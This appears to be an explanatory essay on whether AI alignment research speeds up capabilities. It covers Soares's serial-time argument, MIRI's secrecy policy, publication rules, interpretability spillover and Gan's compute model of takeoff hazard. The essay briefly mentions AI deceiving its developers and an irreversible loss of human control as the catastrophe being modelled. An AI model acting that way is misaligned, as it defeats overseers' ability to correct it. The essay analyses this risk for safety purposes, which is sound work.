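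History provides only loose support for the figure of 25 years. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration to general relativity, and three such steps, one after another, would take 24 years. But nobody knows whether alignment needs three steps, one or none, and famous theoretical breakthroughs are a biased sample of the ways difficult problems get solved.

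### When the conclusion holds

With fixed dates, losing two years changes the outcome only if AI would otherwise arrive in 25 to 27 years. Soares chose 26 years for his example, which is within this range. If AI is 40 years away, alignment still finishes in time. If it is 15 years away, alignment fails with or without the project, and the only remedies are to delay AI or shorten the chunks.

If the arrival date is uncertain, acceleration lowers the chance of finishing the serial work in time by the probability that arrival falls in the window. Suppose the estimated arrival date follows a bell curve centred on 26 years from now, with a standard deviation of 8 years. The table shows the chance that the serial work is finished in time, with and without a project that brings arrival two years closer.

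| Length of each serial chunk | Chance of finishing in time | Chance after losing two years | Project pays if the chance of finishing the divisible work without it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 15 years | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| 25 years | 55% | 45% | 82% |
| 35 years | 13% | 8% | 65% |

The last column assumes that the project completes all the divisible work, and that the chance of others completing it doesn't depend on the arrival date. With 25-year chunks, the project lowers the chance of finishing the serial work from 55 to 45 percent. The project is still worthwhile if, for example, others would have had only a 60 percent chance of finishing the divisible work, because the chance of both parts being ready without the project would then have been 33 percent.

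Soares's conclusion therefore holds only if the serial work will take about as long as the time left, or longer, and the divisible work is nearly certain to get done anyway. He asserts the second condition when he writes that parallel labour "is not the bottleneck". Someone who thinks alignment is short of competent people in every area can accept the rest of his model and reject the conclusion.

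Expecting AI sooner weakens Soares's case less than it might seem. He noted that his median estimate for arrival was less than "decades", so 25-year chunks of work would not be finished in his typical scenario. Lost time matters in the less likely scenarios where AI comes late enough for them to be finished. If the bell curve is centred on 15 years instead of 26, the lost time lowers the chance of finishing from 10.6 percent to 6.7 percent. This is a smaller loss in percentage points than with the curve centred on 26, but it removes more than a third of the chance.

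AI labour could change the result more than any of these adjustments. Suppose that in the last two years before arrival, AI assistance lets researchers do *m* years of serial work per calendar year. With arrival in 26 years, they complete 24 + 2*m* years of serial work. A project that removes two of the early years leaves 22 + 2*m*, which is enough for a 25-year chunk if *m* is at least 1.5. If the project instead removes the two assisted years, 24 ordinary years remain, which is too few for the chunk whatever the value of *m*. With arrival in ten years, *m* has to be at least 8.5 if the project removes no years, and at least 9.5 if it removes two early ones. Whether AI can speed up conceptual work this much is a central question in the later dispute over training AIs to do alignment research.

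### Research near the end, and other replies

In an imaginary conversation in Soares's post, a conscientious capability researcher says that alignment is hard because there is no artificial mind to study yet. The researcher expects that once there is one, the best scientists will want to work on it, with money and public attention behind them. Many more researcher-years would then be available for alignment, even if few calendar years are left.

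Soares answers that this helps only with the parallel part. He also expects the final period to be short, because several groups will make the crucial discoveries at about the same time. He expects researchers to publish many of these discoveries before anyone thinks to stop, thieves to steal others, and excited people to persuade themselves that it's safe to continue. He argues that a field that needs to replace its basic concepts three times cannot do so in five years, however large it becomes.

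A commenter on the post gave a better reply. They found the argument convincing if success requires a comprehensive theory, but suggested that a "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level. Researchers could then use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one, provided their methods stayed ahead of the systems developers built. In the toy model's terms, no chunk would have to take 25 years, because the work would consist of many short steps, each done with better tools than the last. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on AI progressing gradually and on developers waiting when the craft falls behind.

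Another commenter asked whether building powerful AI also requires serial work. If it does, alignment researchers who contribute only to the parallel part of capability research may not make powerful AI arrive sooner. Soares's model assumes the loss of two years. The commenter's objection is weaker if progress comes mainly from more computing power and engineering, which companies can buy.

The model also assumes that people are working on all four chunks, since a chunk makes no progress in a year when nobody works on it. A field that waits three years before starting a 25-year chunk has lost more time than it would lose to Soares's hypothetical project. One commenter pointed out that ranking serial work above parallel work presumes a manager who can tell them apart and assign people accordingly, and that parallel research may be how the field learns which work is serial.

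Most of the ways research could help alignment have not happened yet. As one reader observed, people can therefore reach any conclusion about whether a piece of work is good on balance, and they will want to conclude that their own is. This is a good reason to distrust a laboratory employee who claims two units of alignment for one of capability, and an equally good reason to distrust the 25-year figure, since nobody has measured either.

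An exchange in the comments shows how uncertain these estimates are. One commenter guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how powerful AI will work and having strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another replied that this period was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it. Since they disagreed even about whether the period was positive or negative, they had no shared estimate for judging whether a given project was worthwhile.

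### The exception for theoretical work

Soares still favours alignment research. He thinks that in most scenarios where the long-term future goes well, major progress on alignment is the main reason. He is also more tolerant of capability spillover from agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, which was MIRI's speciality for a long time.

He thinks this work contributes more to the serial part. If it succeeded so well that it raised capability, it would also have taught researchers a great deal about alignment. People in the field do not usually publish record-breaking systems, and most machine learning researchers are focused on other things, so they would be slower to pick up a leaked idea. He admits that if unusual research does shorten the time left, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing two years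 shortens the time left by about a week on average, the same as a 50 percent chance of losing two weeks.

The toy model supports the exception only partly. Even if a theoretical result cut one chunk from 25 years to 15, the other three would still take 25, and a two-year acceleration would still be fatal. To prevent that, the result would have to help with every chunk that would otherwise run out of time. Two of Soares's reasons also concern who does the research and who is watching, which has little to do with serial time. A sceptic could fairly note that the exception covers his own institute's work, though he had criticised the field's other work for years and does not claim that theoretical research is likely to succeed.

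### MIRI's decision to withhold its results

Researchers who worry about spillover but want to continue their work can keep their results private. According to *Information Hazards*, an index of articles on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep results internal unless they decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

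MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which Soares wrote, already said that naming the alignment problem precisely was "a serial challenge", since some confusions can be cleared up only after others. It illustrates the uncertainty about spillover with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts upper and lower bounds on a result, which shows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. Soares thought a good theory of alignment might resemble either, and that it could take years to find out which.

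He also argued that expecting to publish inhibited researchers, who avoided whole areas of thought because they had not checked whether the ideas were dangerous. When MIRI held closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared, participants reported thinking more freely. Soares also doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the physics into equations.

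MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, help others' work and persuade donors. It hoped to offset part of the recruitment problem but expected most of the other problems to remain in full. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy would be useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

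In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind its secrecy policy had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. Outsiders have not seen the withheld ideas, so they cannot tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure or whether any of the ideas would have helped a company build stronger AI.

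In July 2022, Conjecture, the company that criticised the defence of RLHF, published an internal policy for making such decisions. The policy sorts information into secret, private and public categories so that individual researchers do not have to improvise.

### The complaint that secrecy slowed alignment

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 essay, argues that people who worry about AI risk had come to treat delay as an end in itself. According to the essay, alignment researchers avoided promising topics and spoke less freely to one another, and their work became less likely to reach the people who build the most advanced systems. The essay argues that these sacrifices would slow AI progress only slightly, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

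Its best evidence is a statement from someone who had worked on research at MIRI and thought it had been "overly cautious with infosec". The fear was that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capability. If MIRI staff discussed their work with other alignment researchers, that way of thinking might spread to them and then to OpenAI. The former staff member thought there had never been enough evidence for this, and that MIRI should have shared more.

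This complaint matters in Soares's own model, where secrecy gains time if it delays powerful AI and loses time if it slows the longest chain of alignment research. If withholding ideas lengthens a 25-year chain by 1 percent, it has to delay AI by more than three months to be worthwhile. Withholding a small group's theory would rarely delay AI that long. But if secrecy did let researchers think faster, as MIRI reported, it could shorten the chain, at least for those inside the group.

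One researcher who replied to the essay defended a narrower practice for ideas that, if true, anyone building powerful AI must eventually discover. Alignment researchers can withhold such an idea until someone else publishes it, then discuss its implications openly. This researcher found these decisions stressful and never learned whether they were right, but preferred them to a blanket rule.

Publication may also matter less than either side thinks. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in July 2022 that by default nobody cares about theoretical work. He guessed that, without an impressive demonstration, publishing 95 percent of the insights needed for an advance cuts the average time until a stranger implements it by about 10 percent, and publishing all of them cuts it by about 20 percent. Another researcher replied that the few pioneers who matter search obscure literature for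 the piece they lack, and Wentworth accepted that this weakened his case. Relying on obscurity also has a drawback, since work that nobody reads can't help anyone align an AI.

### Rules based on a ratio

In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for a shared policy on which results to publish. Kosoy's post listed questions for debate, and a commenter suggested a rule. The commenter's model assumes that alignment and capability both accumulate, and that the outcome depends on which reaches its threshold first. If nobody knows where the thresholds are, and each paper adds only a little, the rule is to publish a result only if its ratio of alignment to capability is better than that of all future research.

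The reasoning is the same as for the break-even condition. Suppose the world produces 5 units of alignment and 100 of capability a year. A paper that contributes 10 units of capability brings the capability threshold a tenth of a year closer, so the world loses 0.5 units of ordinary alignment progress. The paper is worth publishing if it contributes more than 0.5 units of alignment. This standard is lenient, since a paper with 10 units of capability passes with 0.8 units of alignment but would need 20 under the argument Soares criticises.

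A reply, apparently Kosoy's own, describes a case where the simple rule fails. A researcher produces one result a year, usually with a ratio far better than the world's, but then produces one whose ratio is only slightly better. Suppose the usual results add 5 units of alignment a year and no capability. Total alignment progress is then 10 units a year, so losing a tenth of a year means losing 1 unit. The paper with 0.8 units of alignment beats the rest of the world's ratio, but publishing it causes a net loss of 0.2 units. Good researchers therefore need a higher standard than average ones, because acceleration also cuts short their own future work. Including that work in the comparison corrects the error, but the right decision about one paper then depends on decisions about later ones.

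The same reply argues that if research follows a random path whose average direction leads to failure, moving faster along it does harm even when a paper exactly matches the average ratio. This is because fewer steps remain in which good luck could change the direction.

A participant in another discussion described how a result could do harm without adding any capability. Suppose a method solves a large part of alignment but does nothing about deceptive AI, and several companies mistake it for a full solution. They might then deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. Someone replied that researchers can publish the flaws alongside the method, and that companies will probably build powerful AI whether or not they have a solution. Publishing the flaws reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, since a company that doesn't believe in deceptive AI will ignore the warning.

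The ratio is easier to interpret when both quantities are in the same unit. *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* suggests using time, so that researchers compare how much sooner a result brings a solution to alignment with how much sooner it brings disaster. If alignment progresses at a steady rate, this comparison is equivalent to the break-even condition, because *d*/*s* is the time ordinary research would have needed to gain the same knowledge. Soares's objection still applies, since saving 20 years of parallel work does not bring a solution any sooner if the solution also has to wait for 25 years of sequential work.

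Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) studies a related question, whether published AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The balance depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge on their own. Both factors vary between fields and even between results, which is a reason to doubt that one ratio could be the threshold for all of alignment.

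### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023 Soares applied the argument to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. He had publicly supported this research and still did, but he no longer thought researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He asked them to keep their work closed if it gave them insights that could significantly advance capability. For example, a tool might reveal that large models contain a crude general-purpose search that engineers could easily strengthen.

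Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with AI risk, advised researchers to consider safer topics, or safer areas within interpretability. They advised those who continued to be careful about what they shared and with whom. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who both worked in alignment, argued that there was no general answer. They recommended deciding case by case and asking trusted colleagues for advice on risky results.

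Interpretability has influenced model design in at least one documented case. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. That December, a Stanford-led group published H3, an alternative to attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate words. The group had tested existing alternatives on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. Those alternatives struggled to recall earlier words and compare words across a text, so the group designed H3 to do both. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text better than a comparable transformer.

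Some of the same researchers followed it in early 2023 with Hyena, using a larger set of tasks inspired by interpretability. Hyena matched transformers of modest size with 20 percent less training compute. If the saving had held for the largest models and the whole field had adopted the design, it would have been worth about two months of progress, assuming that compute doubles every six months. But Hyena did not replace the transformer. Researchers had also used similar recall tasks since at least 2014, so the designers might have found the weakness without Anthropic's help. If interpretability deserves a tenth of the credit, its share of the hypothetical two months is about six days.

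The case confirms that interpretability research can lead to better models, but it is little evidence about the rarer discovery that Soares feared, whose effect could be much larger. Ordinary researchers have to decide whether to publish without knowing which kind of result they have, and caution can hold back their work too. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* argued for withholding results, but its writer later added a note that partly retracted the post. The writer now agreed with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that newcomers know too little to judge which results are dangerous, and believed that trying never to advance capability, even indirectly, had held back the writer's own progress.

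## A compute model in which safety research also advances capability

In the arguments about serial time and publication, the pace of safety research and the size of any acceleration were assumptions. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives both from how a laboratory divides its computing power. The model covers only the takeoff period. In one version, safety research speeds up capability research as a side effect, and a regulator who learns this chooses more safety research than before.

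### Three uses for the same chips

A single laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute *K* doubles every six months, whatever it does. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. If capability research gets a share *x* of the compute, capability rises at the rate

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The function φ(*F*) describes how much a model of capability *F* contributes to research. Gan assumes that the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, because better models do better research.

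Because of the square root, a laboratory that halves its research share still works at 71 percent of its former speed. The delay is also shorter than that speed suggests, because compute keeps growing and the laboratory has more of it in the later stages. Halving the research share would lengthen an 18-month takeoff period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute were constant.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, in the same units as before. If safety research gets a share *y* of the compute, the stock grows each month by

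0.086 × (½ + ½√(*y*/0.05)).

At the usual safety share of 5 percent, the expression in brackets equals 1. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from activities such as studying deployed models. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A laboratory that gave all its compute to safety research would learn 2.7 times as fast, so compute can't easily replace calendar time.

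### Danger per month and danger per step

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If *v* is the speed at which capability is rising, the hazard per month is

(*h*(*F*) + *j*(*F*) × *v*) × exp(−*S*).

*h*(*F*) is the state risk, called state hazard earlier, for each month that a model of capability *F* is in use. Each month, the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions, and people have more chances to misuse it. *j*(*F*) is the step risk, or step hazard, for each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion.

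*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares development to a climbing expedition. Each day spent high on the mountain is dangerous, and so is each stretch of the climb. A slower party spends more days there but climbs the same distance. Similarly, if a laboratory's safety knowledge stays the same, taking twice as long to move between two levels of capability doubles its state risk over that stretch but leaves its step risk unchanged.

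Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower laboratory reaches each capability level with more of it. Going slower is safer only if this extra protection outweighs the extra exposure. Speeding up has the opposite effects, so the same comparison determines whether spillover from safety research is harmful.

### Where the numbers come from

The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario. In that example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Gan defines full speed as giving 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

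Nobody has estimated any of these scenario inputs from data, and the results show only what follows if they are right. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent, which was the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of only 5 to 10 percent. Gan uses higher figures because these forecasts include futures in which AI develops slowly or carefully, while the model considers only a takeoff at full speed.

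The model also assumes that half of the cumulative hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it arises in the upper half of the capability range. Progress accelerates so sharply that the laboratory crosses this upper half in the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 per month at the start to 1.2 per month at the end, according to the figures in Gan's paper on risk ceilings.

The learning rate of 0.086 per month has the weakest support. The AI Futures Project judged that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues at its usual share. The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The year of learning cuts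 the hazard of everything that follows from 1.386 to 0.493. A learning rate of 0.086 therefore gives a total hazard of 0.511, which matches the 40 percent estimate.

The learning rate is therefore calculated from a judgement about how far regulation lowers the probability. The same method would have given a rate of 0.060 if the regime had cut the probability only to 50 percent, and 0.117 if it had cut it to 30 percent.

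### What extra safety compute buys

In the model, a regulator chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory. There is also a limit on how much service customers may lose, which Gan calls the service budget. In the main comparisons, this budget is 11.5 percent of the service customers would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, or about 2.1 months of average service.

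Customers lose service when the regulator takes compute from them, and also when it slows capability research, since better models then arrive later. How much a delay harms them depends on what happens to the research compute once the takeoff period ends. Under full redeployment, customers can use all of it immediately and their share jumps to 95 percent, while under no redeployment they can't use any of it and stay at 45 percent. Delay harms them much more under full redeployment, because it postpones the jump.

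With the 11.5 percent budget and full redeployment, the regulator sacrifices the least by taking extra safety compute from customers. It can then raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the takeoff period, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Capability still arrives on its original dates.

Spending the same budget early lowers the probability to 51 percent. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the hazard, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them while the stock is small and the models are weak. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the constant share lowers it to 16.3 percent and the early schedule lowers it to 13.8 percent.

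### Choosing before the technology is known

These results assume that safety research has no effect on capability. Gan relaxes this assumption in an exercise where the regulator must fix constant shares before knowing how safety research works. The regulator faces 13 possibilities, which Gan calls technologies. Ten have no spillover to capability and differ in how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, whether learning speeds up as total compute grows, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff period. The other three include spillover, alone or combined with other changes.

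In the technologies with spillover, a unit of safety compute contributes as much to capability as 0.2 units of capability research. At any given date and level of capability, this multiplies the speed of progress, relative to the usual allocation, by

√((*x* + 0.2*y*) / 0.51).

At the usual shares, *x* + 0.2*y* = 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.51, so the multiplier is 1. The full-speed path is therefore the same with or without spillover, and only a change in the shares can change the speed. The 0.2 is an assumption, like the rest of the scenario.

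The regulator judges each allocation by its regret, which is the increase in the probability of catastrophe over the best feasible allocation for the true technology. It chooses the allocation with the smallest worst-case regret among those that stay within the service budget and the deadline under all 13 technologies. Gan searched 11,804 combinations of shares, in steps of half a percentage point.

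Under full redeployment, the chosen allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows the probability of catastrophe for nine of the technologies.

| How safety research works | At full speed | With the chosen allocation | Best affordable result if the regulator had known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
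| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Loses half its protection as capability rises | 87.4% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Speeds up as total compute grows | 59.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Baseline, but danger continues undiminished afterwards | 99.98% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Baseline with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Speeds up with compute, with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% |
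| Weak, loses protection, with spillover | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% |

In the ten technologies without spillover, the regret from not knowing the truth is zero under full redeployment and at most 0.15 percentage points under no redeployment. With spillover, the largest regret is 5.90 points under full redeployment and 4.86 under no redeployment. The 5.90 comes from the technology that combines spillover with learning that speeds up as compute grows. Spillover alone produces a regret of 5.44 points.

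The regulator loses little by not knowing how productive safety research is, because the answer hardly affects its decision. An allocation costs customers the same whether the research turns out to be brilliant or mediocre, and in nearly every case the regulator should buy as much of it as the budget allows. Gan finds that learning whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.90.

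The pattern holds for larger budgets and when the other parameters change. When Gan varied those parameters one at a time, the regret without spillover was at most 1.13 points, and the regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7 points.

### Why the regulator would buy more safety research

Spillover does much less damage than the regret of more than five points might suggest. With the chosen allocation, it raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.05 to 58.68 percent. The formula for the speed of progress implies that the takeoff period ends about six days early. Measured in cumulative hazard, spillover cancels about 3 percent of the benefit of the extra safety compute, close to the 4 percent that the simple break-even formula gives.

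Most of the regret comes from missing the chance to end the takeoff period earlier. When it ends earlier, customers sooner get better models and 95 percent of the compute, up from 35.5 percent. By then the laboratory has about eight times as much compute as it started with, so saving even six days is valuable. By Gan's figures for the losses from delay, the earlier finish makes up for about a third of the service that customers gave up for safety research.

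A regulator who knew this in advance could use the saving for more safety research. By a rough reconstruction from the same figures, the budget would then allow a safety share of about 19 percent instead of 14.5, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.2 percent. Without that knowledge, the regulator has to stay at 14.5 percent, because the larger share would exceed the budget if there were no spillover.

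In Gan's results, when customers are paying for safety research and its share is 14.8 percent, one more percentage point of safety research lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.033, while one more point of capability research raises it by about 0.008. Extra safety compute would therefore do harm only if it advanced capability at least four times as effectively as capability research does. Some individual discoveries might do that, but a whole safety programme almost certainly wouldn't.

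### Why a researcher might conclude the opposite

Soares and Conjecture treat spillover as a reason to withhold results or avoid certain projects. They could accept everything in the table, since it confirms that spillover makes a given amount of safety research less valuable. Their advice differs from Gan's mainly because they are advising people with less power.

A regulator who sets all three compute shares can undo the acceleration. Cutting capability research from 50 to 48.1 percent of compute would put the laboratory back on its original dates, even with 14.5 percent in safety research and the full spillover. An alignment researcher deciding whether to publish a paper can't order this cut. The researcher can prevent only the acceleration from their own work, and only by withholding the paper or not doing the work.

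The two sides also value time differently. In Gan's model, delay deprives customers of service. Faster progress restores some of that service, which the regulator trades for more safety because it aims to minimise risk within the budget. If the regulator left the gain with customers, the only effect of spillover on risk would be the 0.6-point increase. Somebody who would gladly wait ten more years for powerful AI gains nothing from faster progress, so for them spillover is only a drawback.

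The model also confines the spillover to one laboratory. If a published safety method helps every company, the regulated laboratory can't cancel the effect by reducing its own research. A method that attracts investors could make the total stock of compute grow faster, which the model rules out by assumption. Gan's equations treat all safety knowledge as interchangeable, which Soares disputes in his argument about serial time.

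Gan's assumptions about control are the more realistic ones for a government or chief executive dividing up a laboratory's compute, but they fit an independent alignment researcher poorly.

### The value of a month

To work out how much safety work makes up for a month of acceleration, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates the "value of a month", the cumulative hazard saved by arriving one month later. This is the rise in cumulative hazard caused by a small increase in the share of compute that goes to capability research, divided by the number of months the increase saves.

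In that paper's scenario, three competing laboratories each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. One more percentage point brings the end of the takeoff period forward by 0.11 months and adds about 0.009 to the cumulative hazard. The value of a month is therefore about 0.083.

This is about 6 percent of the total of 1.39. To break even, safety work that causes one month of acceleration must lower all later hazard by about 6 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the value of a month falls to 0.017 and the total to 0.29, so the ratio is still about 6 percent. People who disagree about how dangerous the takeoff period is can therefore agree on the percentage if they accept the rest of the scenario.

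The simple break-even formula would require about 8 percent, the proportion of later hazard that an ordinary month of safety research removes. Most of the difference comes from state risk, which the simple formula leaves out. Arriving a month earlier adds about 0.108 to the cumulative hazard because the laboratory has less safety knowledge at each stage, but subtracts about 0.026 because the exposure is shorter.

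The original result concerns changes in the share of compute devoted to capability research. Applying the value of a month to spillover extends that result. The extension is reasonable when spillover acts like a little extra research compute throughout the takeoff period, as it does in the exercise with 13 technologies. In that exercise, with about 15 percent of compute in safety research, the value of a month is about 0.073, so an acceleration of six days, or 0.2 months, should add about 0.015 to the cumulative hazard. The increase from 58.05 to 58.68 percent matches that amount.

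Suppose a safety method raises capability as much as 10 percent more research compute would. Using it throughout an 18-month takeoff ends the takeoff about 16 days sooner. To compensate, the method has to lower later hazard by a little over 3 percent, not counting the possibility that others would have found it anyway.

The percentage depends on the length of the takeoff. A month of acceleration increases the total hazard by only about 3 percent if a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months, and by about 7.5 percent if it lasts 36 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each month avoided removes more of it.

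It also matters which part of the takeoff period gets shorter. Gan calculates the effect of pausing for a month at different dates, with safety research continuing at its usual share. A short pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117 per month of pause. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and disappears just before month 16. After that, a pause adds risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. By the same reasoning, safety work that shortened only the last two months would make catastrophe less likely.

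That last conclusion depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because a system that outperforms top experts and remains under control can help align its successors. If the final system is itself dangerous, reaching it sooner is much less attractive.

### When arriving earlier is safer

The value of a month can also be negative from start to finish. If safety research produces no knowledge, a slower laboratory spends more time at every level of capability without gaining any protection. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

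Gan credits the reasoning to *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. According to Gan, they show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when stagnation is not safe. If a civilisation is in danger every year it stays at its present level of technology, moving past that level sooner leaves less time for something to go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity and study how fast it should grow. Gan's model also lets a laboratory choose between safety and capability, so it can be used to study how the laboratory uses the time.

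Earlier arrival can lower risk even if safety research works. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the case of a state risk that is the same at every level of capability, with no step risk. For illustration, if the state risk is 0.05 per month before any safety knowledge, and knowledge grows by 0.086 per month, the cumulative hazard is 0.457 over 18 months and 0.446 over 17. The laboratory has learned the same amount by month 17 in both cases, so the longer takeoff only adds a month of exposure.

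Delay reduces risk in the main scenario because danger rises steeply with capability. Extra time at the start, when models are fairly safe, produces knowledge that protects against the much larger hazard at the end. But with the 14.8 percent safety share that customers pay for, slowing capability research lowers the cumulative hazard only if safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Below that level, the acceleration from spillover would be a benefit.

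Within this model, therefore, someone who thinks present alignment research is nearly worthless should worry less about its spillovers. Few pessimists are likely to accept this, because they tend to expect the greatest danger from the final system, but the baseline assumes that the danger stops once that system exists.

Compute keeps growing while a laboratory pauses. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the laboratory then has enough compute to rush through the most dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201. This result holds only if step risk is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger from new steps, the rush could add more hazard than it removes, which is the worry about a sudden leap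 after a pause.

### Limits of the model

Gan acknowledges that the hazard functions are assumptions, and some of the model's conclusions depend heavily on them. If the full state risk of the final system persists after the takeoff period and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the chosen allocation leaves a 99.3 percent probability of catastrophe. Regret is also a poor guide in such cases. It is small in the last row of the table because every feasible allocation leaves the probability of catastrophe close to 100 percent.

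The exercise with 13 technologies considers only constant shares on a grid. A regulator who could vary the shares over time, or choose values between grid points, might do better than the choice the exercise treats as informed. The regulator in the exercise also learns nothing along the way, whereas a real one would see capability arriving ahead of schedule and could adjust. However, six days spread over 18 months would be hard to detect, and auditors have difficulty telling safety research from capability research even when they can see how the chips are used.

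The model includes only one of the three routes by which safety work can bring powerful AI closer, capability spillover. It omits the investment route because compute grows at the same rate however safe the laboratory appears to investors. It also omits the deployment route, because state risk depends on how capable the current AI model is and how much safety knowledge exists, and the laboratory makes no separate decision about when to release it. The estimate that spillover cancels about 3 percent of the benefit of extra safety compute therefore covers only one route, at an assumed spillover strength of 0.2.

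This version represents rivals only by the 12-month deadline. They don't copy the laboratory's methods, speed up when it does, or take more risks when safety improves.

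## What competing developers do when AI becomes safer

In the takeoff model with a single laboratory, a regulator sets the pace, so a discovery that makes AI less dangerous doesn't tempt anybody to go faster. Companies that set their own pace may respond to such a discovery by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. If they do, alignment research can bring powerful AI sooner even when it doesn't improve capabilities or attract money.

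### How a safety breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines whether breakthroughs in AI safety always make AI systems safer. In its model, each developer chooses how much performance to seek, and higher performance reduces safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals, but a disaster hurts everyone. A breakthrough in alignment lowers the risk at every level of performance. Developers can then keep their old performance at a lower risk, or raise performance until the risk returns to its old level.

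Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the interactive version of the model, compares this to people taking more chances when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. That extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but competition between developers can cancel all of it.

A small example shows how. Suppose that two companies choose performance levels *p* and *q*, and that each one's chance of winning the market is its share of the total. Every point of performance adds *c* to the cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe leaves both companies with nothing. The first company's expected share of the prize is

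*p*/(*p* + *q*) × exp(−*c*(*p* + *q*)).

When both companies have the same performance, *p*, one more point raises a company's chance of winning by a proportion of about 1/(2*p*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of about *c*. Neither company gains by changing its performance when these two proportions are equal, at *p* = 1/(2*c*). With *c* = 0.02, each company chooses 25 points and the cumulative hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent probability of catastrophe.

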